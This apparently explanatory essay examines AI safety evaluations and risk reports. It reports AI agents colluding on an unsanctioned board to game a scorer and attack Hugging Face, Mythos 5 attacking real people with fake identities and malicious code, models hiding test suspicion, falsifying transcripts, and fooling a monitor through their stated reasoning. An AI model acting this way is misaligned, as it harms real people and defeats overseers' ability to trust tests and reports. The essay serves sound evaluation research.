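Evaluators usually check whether a model recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. They can also ask it afterwards what the task was for. When Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5, 45% of its answers identified the task as at least partly an alignment test, although it had raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Some of that gap must arise because the question prompts the model to think about the tester's purpose. But a model that can work out the purpose when asked may also have done so earlier without writing it down.

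A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In July, Anthropic explained three of the incidents by saying that the models believed their targets were part of a simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. It later regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

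The company changed its mind after rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

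Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. For instance, an internal research model treated 31% of the evidence it saw as a sign of the real internet. A separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the task, did so for 66%.

Interpretability tools can look for beliefs that a model doesn't express, but in these incidents they only "weakly suggested" a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state. Altering the evidence is more convincing because it measures how recognition affects behaviour, which the weighted average requires. Mythos 5 was continuing from a summary of earlier work, and Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 details to that summary indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these details, Mythos 5 usually said, when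 asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

### Agents that studied their scorer

Cheating is now common enough to affect capability scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. At that rate, a model with a 50% success rate on such tasks would succeed without cheating at most 42% of the time. The effect can be much larger, as it was in METR's two very different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

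The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

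Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. They were reluctant to use this method because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They later spent much of their effort trying to trick that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

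As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If the agents had submitted the flags, the test would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody could solve. One simple safeguard is to include some impossible tasks on purpose, because any pass on one of them must come from cheating or a fault in the test.

The incident also undermines the assumption that the trials were independent. Agents on the board shared methods, assigned one another work and sometimes risked their own tasks to get information for the group, so their results can't count as 1,200 separate measurements of what one agent would do.

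These agents behaved worse because they knew they were being scored. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. A model may behave well when it suspects a test of its conduct but badly when it thinks only its score matters, so testers have to check the zero assumed in the earlier worked example.

METR's account of the agents' motives is fairly strong, since it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning. It is less informative about how common such behaviour is. Three investigators had six days on site, couldn't run the main model involved, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

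Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained in a way that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This positive control shows that the test can detect the behaviour, at least in a model that doesn't try to hide it.

### Mythos 5 and the real internet

Later in July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure their full ability, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake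 identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. UK AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the model sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Still, the 21% comes from one unusual exercise and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

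Anthropic's tests before release had given little warning, and the company had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. That is a simpler explanation for the miss than evaluation awareness. More convincing versions of the old tests would not have filled this gap.

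### Better training or more suspicion?

AISI and Anthropic have each simulated exercises of this kind with several models. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the Claude models that followed it.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

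Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counts more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and because its automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agree on the improvement but disagree about its cause.

Anthropic thinks better training is probably responsible. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in scenarios kept out of training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic's results also count against the alternative explanation that the newer models did better because they recognised more of the simulations. These models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the situation was fake, so noticing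 the simulation seems to have made harm more likely, and more recognition of that kind would have raised their rates of harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, and models that suspect one generally don't attack. AISI therefore can't confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to alignment. Anthropic's evidence from training doesn't settle this, because it also comes from simulated tests that a model might recognise.

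The large drop in the attack rate suggests at least some real improvement over Mythos 5. If recognition explained the whole drop, Opus 5 would still attack in about 61% of the runs it believed were real, so an overall rate of 1% would require it to recognise more than 98% of runs as tests and behave well in all of them. A model could do that without writing down its suspicions, but it would have to be remarkably good at detecting tests. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is less certain, because recognising only about 88% of runs would be enough to explain a fall from 8% to 1%.

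Runs that a newer model clearly takes to be real would be the best evidence. If there were as few as 30 such runs and it attacked in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its attack rate in such runs would be about 10%, far below 61%.

The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret because two tests rank GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attacks from Astra than from Sol. In its comparison of eight models, the rates were 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol.

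The scenarios differ, which may be enough to reverse the ranking. Recognising the tests could also have biased both of Astra's results. The model usually treated AISI's simulation as fake, so 32% may be too high, and if it recognised that OpenAI was testing its alignment, 0% may be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

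### What realism costs

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI's July exercise was very realistic in one respect, because the model had access to the real internet, but the model then targeted real people. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. That is clearly right, but it will push testers towards simulations, which are easier for models to recognise.

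It is hard to make a simulation convincing when another language model has to write it. Anthropic gives the example of messages that are supposed to come from humans but read like a model's writing. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

Testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was fake. Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when the target was a real person, and some models say they are in a simulation even during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation the model recognises as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems sensible as long as testers don't assume that the misbehaviour is equally frequent in real use.

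### Evidence from real use

Data from real use avoids most of the problems of simulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring, supported by testing before release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use.

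The drawback is that the evidence is available only once the model is in use, and even internal use may be too late. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. He is among the evaluators who want outside testing to begin during training.

Ordinary usage data could also help estimate how often a test's conditions arise in practice, which simulations can't measure, and this wouldn't require waiting for a disaster. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions in its hacking scenarios, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in real use. If they arose in one task in 10,000, and Opus 5 then acted harmfully 31% of the time, as estimated in simulation, the overall rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

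### Reading the transcripts

A transcript shows how a model reached its answer, so reading it is the most direct way to find cheating. It is also the easiest remedy for developers to apply to tests they have already run. The difficulty is the number of transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of runs with internet access that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

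Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. Those incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it began the wider search.

A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the company's own incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Given the same transcript without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Testers can therefore learn more by grading each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and having people read the cases where the verdicts differ. They also need records that the model can't alter, since METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident.

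## How accurate are the experts who turn results into a risk level?

Even if testers elicit well, grade well and read every transcript, their results don't give the developer a risk level. Suppose a model completes 60% of the attacks in a hacking test. The damage it would cause in a year also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often safeguards would stop them, how many would have succeeded without it and how much damage each success would do. The test provides almost none of this information. Someone has to estimate the rest, and that assessor's errors change the reported result just as a grader's do.

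Risk levels depend more on expert judgement as tests saturate. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous and another thinks there is a 40% chance. They use a rule-out test that a dangerous model would fail 5% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. If the model fails, their estimates drop to 0.2% and about 6%, and they may well agree to release it. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimates at 2% and 40%, so the decision depends on which expert the company listens to.

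Tests for loss of control were weak from the start. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

### Fifty forecasts at 10%

An expert who gives probabilities is well calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. If the expert gives each of 50 events a 10% chance, about 5 should happen. If 15 happen, the expert has been underestimating the chances, since a well-calibrated expert would see at least 15 less than 0.01% of the time. Eight events would be weak evidence of this, because a well-calibrated expert would see at least 8 about 12% of the time.

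Those figures assume that the events are independent, which is rarely true of forecasts about AI. Fifty questions about what models will do by next summer all depend partly on the speed of progress, so an expert who misjudges that speed will get many of them wrong. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 questions provide about as much information as five independent ones, based on the design-effect formula used for clustered trials.

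Good calibration alone isn't enough. If one model in ten turns out to be dangerous, an expert who gives every model a 10% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone decide which model to hold back.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check forecasts of them this way. Two experts might put the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and 1.5%. Their estimates imply 97% and 86% chances, respectively, of ten years without one, so a decade without such an epidemic would barely favour the first expert. It would take about 190 years without one to shift the odds between them tenfold, and AI would change too much in that time for the comparison to be meaningful.

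Researchers test experts' accuracy with proxy questions, which can be answered within months or a few years and draw on some of the knowledge needed to estimate risk. They might ask when a model will match virologists on a written test, or how many novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help. A good record on such questions is at best indirect evidence that an expert can estimate risk accurately, because someone who predicts test scores well may know nothing about how many people want to start an epidemic.

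### The virology forecast that was already out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked both kinds of question in 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

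Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests by FRI and SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

An error like this can distort a risk estimate even if the expert understands the danger perfectly. Suppose an expert accepts both medians and sees a 20% chance that the capabilities will exist by 2028. The expert's overall estimate for that year is:

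0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%

If the capabilities already exist, the same beliefs imply 1.5%, nearly three times as much. The virology result alone doesn't justify raising the estimate all the way to 1.5%, because that figure depends on several capabilities existing. The fivefold increase is also a judgement that nobody has been able to check.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later asked experts and forecasters to predict the result of the 153-participant laboratory trial that the research group Active Site was running to test whether AI helped novices with molecular biology. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the experts and forecasters also registered in advance how different outcomes would change their forecasts of biological risk. This is good practice because an expert who has committed to a number can't easily explain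 away an awkward result.

After the participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together. This made the estimates more reliable, but not necessarily more accurate. People tend to move towards the middle when they see what others think, even if they learn nothing else, so the convergence doesn't show how much they learned from the trial.

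Experts could also overcorrect. The trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, so an expert who inferred practical help directly from the virology score would have overestimated how much the models helped.

### Surprised by the speed of AI research

Forecasts about AI research seem to have erred in the same direction as the virology forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI is "already much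 better at AI research than I had realized".

Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, or nearer 3. METR's estimate and Greenblatt's forecast may also measure slightly different things. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would make the speedup due to AI about 1.8 times.

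A few named people are not a fair sample of experts, because people surprised by a result have more reason to write about it. Not all of them were surprised, though, and Mowshowitz says he wasn't. FRI's study is better evidence because FRI chose the panel before anyone knew the answer. If experts do tend to underestimate what models can do, the risk levels most likely to be wrong are those based on a model being too weak to cause harm.

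### How Anthropic reaches "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public example of experts turning results into a risk level. Its 186 pages cover three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

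Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, and thought the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. Its argument has eight main claims. Some draw mostly on tests, such as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Others concern safeguards, such as the claim that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. No test can establish the seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

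One of Anthropic's claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims.

| Basis for the claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that the current models received | Somewhat unlikely |
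| Its alignment assessment of the current models | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence gets as far as "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. To see how much this matters, let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" mean 35%, and suppose that each line of evidence would bring an expert down to that figure from a starting point of 50%. If the four are independent, the expert can multiply the odds:

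0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

The chance of hidden misalignment is then about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the four lines overlap completely, the last three add nothing and the chance stays at 20%.

The truth must lie somewhere in between, and the overlap is probably large. A model that hid its misalignment well would look fine in the alignment assessment, and earlier models that did the same would have left a reassuring record. Anthropic lists one shared weakness among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* picks out another from the company's disclosures. Training had put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so anything Anthropic concluded from reading it is less certain.

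Past experience is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If Anthropic had thoroughly examined ten earlier models and found no hidden misalignment in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that have it would still be 26%. That figure fits "unlikely" but is much too high for "very unlikely". The bound also assumes that the examinations would have found any hidden misalignment.

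Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be about as well behaved as Opus 4.8, but in simulations the UK AI Security Institute ran soon afterwards, Mythos 5 attacked far more often. This result is evidence against the report's claim that the expected harm from hidden misalignment in particular circumstances is low. It is weaker evidence against the "very unlikely" claim, and doesn't refute it, because that claim concerns misalignment that shows up everywhere.

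Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. Claude's criticisms could be useful because anyone can check whether they are right, but its approval is very weak evidence that the assessment is right, since a misaligned model would also have strong reason to approve.

### Asking the staff

For automated research, Anthropic has relied more on what its employees think. In its February report, it argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

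The miscount probably made little difference to the result. If 16 people answer a survey and none thinks the model can replace a researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who think so is about 17%. With 15 answers, it is about 18%. The larger problem is that the survey measures only what staff believe about the model. If they all share the same mistaken impression, surveying more of them will not correct it.

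People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In an earlier system card, Anthropic reported that heavy users estimated their own speedup at a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The forum commenter wunan doubted these figures, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff voting in informal polls said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But a twelvefold speedup for individuals could be consistent with a twofold speedup for the company. If hands-on work took half the time needed to develop a model, and it became 12 times faster while training runs took as long as before, development would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

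METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and different framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. In its May review, METR also objected to something no survey could fix. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but research could speed up dangerously well before that.

### October: the same risk level for a different reason

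METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

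Experts can agree on the level of risk but disagree about its causes in ways that matter a great deal for the next model. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model has to be misaligned, be capable enough and get past the safeguards. The two hypothetical experts below reach the same risk figure.

| | Chance it is capable enough | Chance it is misaligned | Chance safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
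| First expert | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Second expert | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |

If a new model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the first expert's estimate rises to 1% and the second's to 10%. The October reviewers are closer to the second expert, so their agreement that risk was low in July is weak evidence about the risk in December. Capability also changes faster than the other factors and, judging by the virology forecast, experts may be more prone to underestimate it than the others.

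Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods in the report would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the sensitivity problem from earlier sections, applied to a whole argument. Suppose a company's process would rate the risk "low" for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous beforehand, a "low" rating would reduce that chance only to about 17%. Nobody knows the real percentages. To estimate them, a developer would have to run a model it knows is dangerous through the entire process, including the final judgement, and see whether its experts still called the risk low.

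### November: just below two

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as the company's belief that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

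METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That seems right, because the public wording was consistent with the central estimate but made a number very close to two look clearly below it.

METR's own estimate is no more precise. Its main benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the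 data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent rise look larger than it is. However, the newest unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump.

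The headline "about twice as fast" is therefore a judgement, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. It also draws on evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. If Mowshowitz is right about what the team had expected, its members changed their minds because of the evidence, which is one reason to take the judgement seriously.

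Someone can believe both that the threshold may have been crossed and that the risk was low, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement with Anthropic was about whether it was time to act on the warning. Because the estimate was so close to two, a reasonable amount of further analysis probably wouldn't have settled that. A company can decide in advance to treat a plausible crossing as a crossing, as OpenAI did when it applied its High safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

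### More access or a harder subject?

METR's two reviews differed in depth and access, so comparing them may not show that METR found more to worry about once it had inside access. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in what they call a relatively lightweight review. For November, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even then they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

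But the two reviews also had different subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of access. The earlier reviews help a little. They began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date of review | Subject | METR's conclusion | What METR worked from |
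|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | Unredacted drafts and other private material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Unredacted report and other private material |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk, but the report doesn't show it | Report and some private material |
| October 2026 | Misalignment of the July models | Probably low risk, mainly because capabilities were limited | Internal report only |
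| November 2026 | Automated research by the July models | Low risk, but early-warning threshold plausibly crossed | Eleven weeks of data and interviews |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk every time, but its confidence in the arguments changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the March review accepted the company's conclusion about much weaker models. By May, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on automated research if it had only had the evidence in the report.

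The May and November reviews have the same subject, and access increased greatly between them, but unfortunately so did the models' capability. For misalignment, the October reviewers were more sceptical than the March reviewers despite seeing less private material, so more access can't explain the increased scepticism. Stronger models and the summer's misalignment incidents are likelier causes.

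Comparing what METR could learn from public and private evidence about the same models at the same time better isolates the effect of access. In October, examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, the private report put the acceleration closer to the threshold than the public wording implied. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated growth in benchmark scores from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9, though some of those models were also newer.

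In all three cases, private evidence made the situation look more worrying, as one would expect if companies are more comfortable publishing reassuring evidence. But in May, evidence from outside the report led METR to accept that the risk was very low. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and months after release nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

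How much access helps reviewers probably depends on what they are assessing. An acceleration in research shows up in benchmark scores, computing records and staff numbers, so people who can see those records can narrow their estimates of it. Hidden misalignment may not show up in any record the company keeps. Eleven weeks inside Anthropic would have let the October reviewers check its monitoring and training much more thoroughly, and they might have found known problems that the report had understated. They would still have needed experiments with deliberately misaligned models to learn whether the company's methods could detect misalignment.

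The experts' accuracy is also easier to check for automated research. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results on internal measures. Once that model exists, anyone with both the forecasts and the results can see how far off the forecasts were, and after several models they could begin to measure calibration.

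## Do developers report enough for outsiders to check the measurement?

METR's reviewers could see records that Anthropic had never published. Almost everyone else who wants to check a safety claim has only the developer's system card and perhaps a risk report. The details the developer chose to include determine what they can check.

### What a reader needs

A model card might state that a model refused 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons without giving the number of requests, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. If the developer saw 1 harmful answer in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If it saw 100 in 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

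Counts are only one of the details that readers need.

| What the developer should report | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The threat: who might do harm, and how | Whether the test concerns a realistic route to harm |
| The tasks: their source, examples, and how many are variants of one another | Whether they match the skill of concern, and how much independent evidence they provide |
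| The effort: model version, safeguards, tools and token budget | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small budget |
| The number of attempts per task, and how they combine into one verdict | Whether two success rates are comparable |
| Exact counts, with both numbers in the same unit | How precise the rate is |
| The grader's true-positive and false-positive rates on this model's answers | How far the reported rate may be from the true one |
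| An interval that allows for related tasks | Whether a difference between models could be chance |
| The decision rule, fixed before the test | Whether any result would have changed the decision |

A developer can add most of these later if it has kept its records, but it has to set its decision rule before seeing the results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the model has a 41% chance of looking safe on at least one, and the developer could then choose to rely on that one. Even an honest developer might do this, because every test has flaws and people look harder for them when they dislike the result.

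Several groups have written reporting standards. Under STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, developers should report why a test is relevant to the threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how they interpreted the results. Canada's industry department, ISED, advises more generally in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should provide enough information for readers to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

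Kaur proposes a more detailed template for red-teaming tests that find no harm. The developer fills in 22 entries for each model and each category of harm. They include the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related answers, and the procedure's success rate against a positive control. Kaur argues that developers already have all the data they need. That is surely true of the counts, but seems too optimistic for some other entries, such as how often the same procedure would find harm in an acceptable model.

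The template also has no separate entry for grader error. This matters less for clean results, because a grader that misses harmful answers will usually miss them in the positive control too. Readers would need the grader's error rates to interpret any other result.

### One exact count in nine documents

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers disclosed safety results. The documents gave both the exact numerator and the exact denominator of a harm rate for only one outcome. None of them gave the information about related answers that readers need to interpret the rates.

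The only exact count seems to be in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 (2023). Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Even this count doesn't show how often the model responded harmfully. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card gives only the number of prompts that produced a harmful response, not the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced one, the rate is 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%. If all five responses to each were harmful, it is 1.2%. Over a million similar requests, that is the difference between about 2,400 harmful responses and 12,000.

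Kaur calls the review preliminary. It covers only nine documents, and at least one is three years old, so it is weak evidence about the cards companies publish today. But the *Frontier Lag* audit and Chouldechova and colleagues found similar gaps in published research.

### 476,000 words

Developers publish a great deal. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's reports are the longest on average.

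Campsie and colleagues found the models hard to compare because companies often run different tests. Even when companies run the same test, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or reasoning settings. Some model cards contain dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. xAI published almost nothing of the kind until Grok 4.6. Campsie and colleagues accept that a company's own test can be a good one, since companies often write new tests because the old ones no longer work. But this leaves readers with few results to compare across companies.

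A longer system card helps outsiders check a measurement only if it includes the details they need, such as the grader's false-positive rate. Reporting many tests also gives developers more freedom to choose which results to stress, unless they fixed the decision rule beforehand.

A useful report of one test can be short, as in this invented example: "The grader flagged 12 of 3,000 answers as harmful. Each answer was to a different request, and the requests came from 300 unrelated templates with ten variants each. The grader caught 45 of 50 planted harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless ones. We had decided in advance to add safeguards if it flagged more than 10." A reader can calculate from this that the true harm rate is probably nearer 0.2% than the reported 0.4%, see that the evidence comes from 300 templates rather than 3,000 separate requests, and check whether the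 developer followed its own rule.

Campsie and colleagues tried to condense each model's results into a summary the size of a trading card. This may help people find the main facts, but it can't make results comparable if the companies measured different things.

### Anthropic's advice and one of its own cards

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, gives recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", because when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

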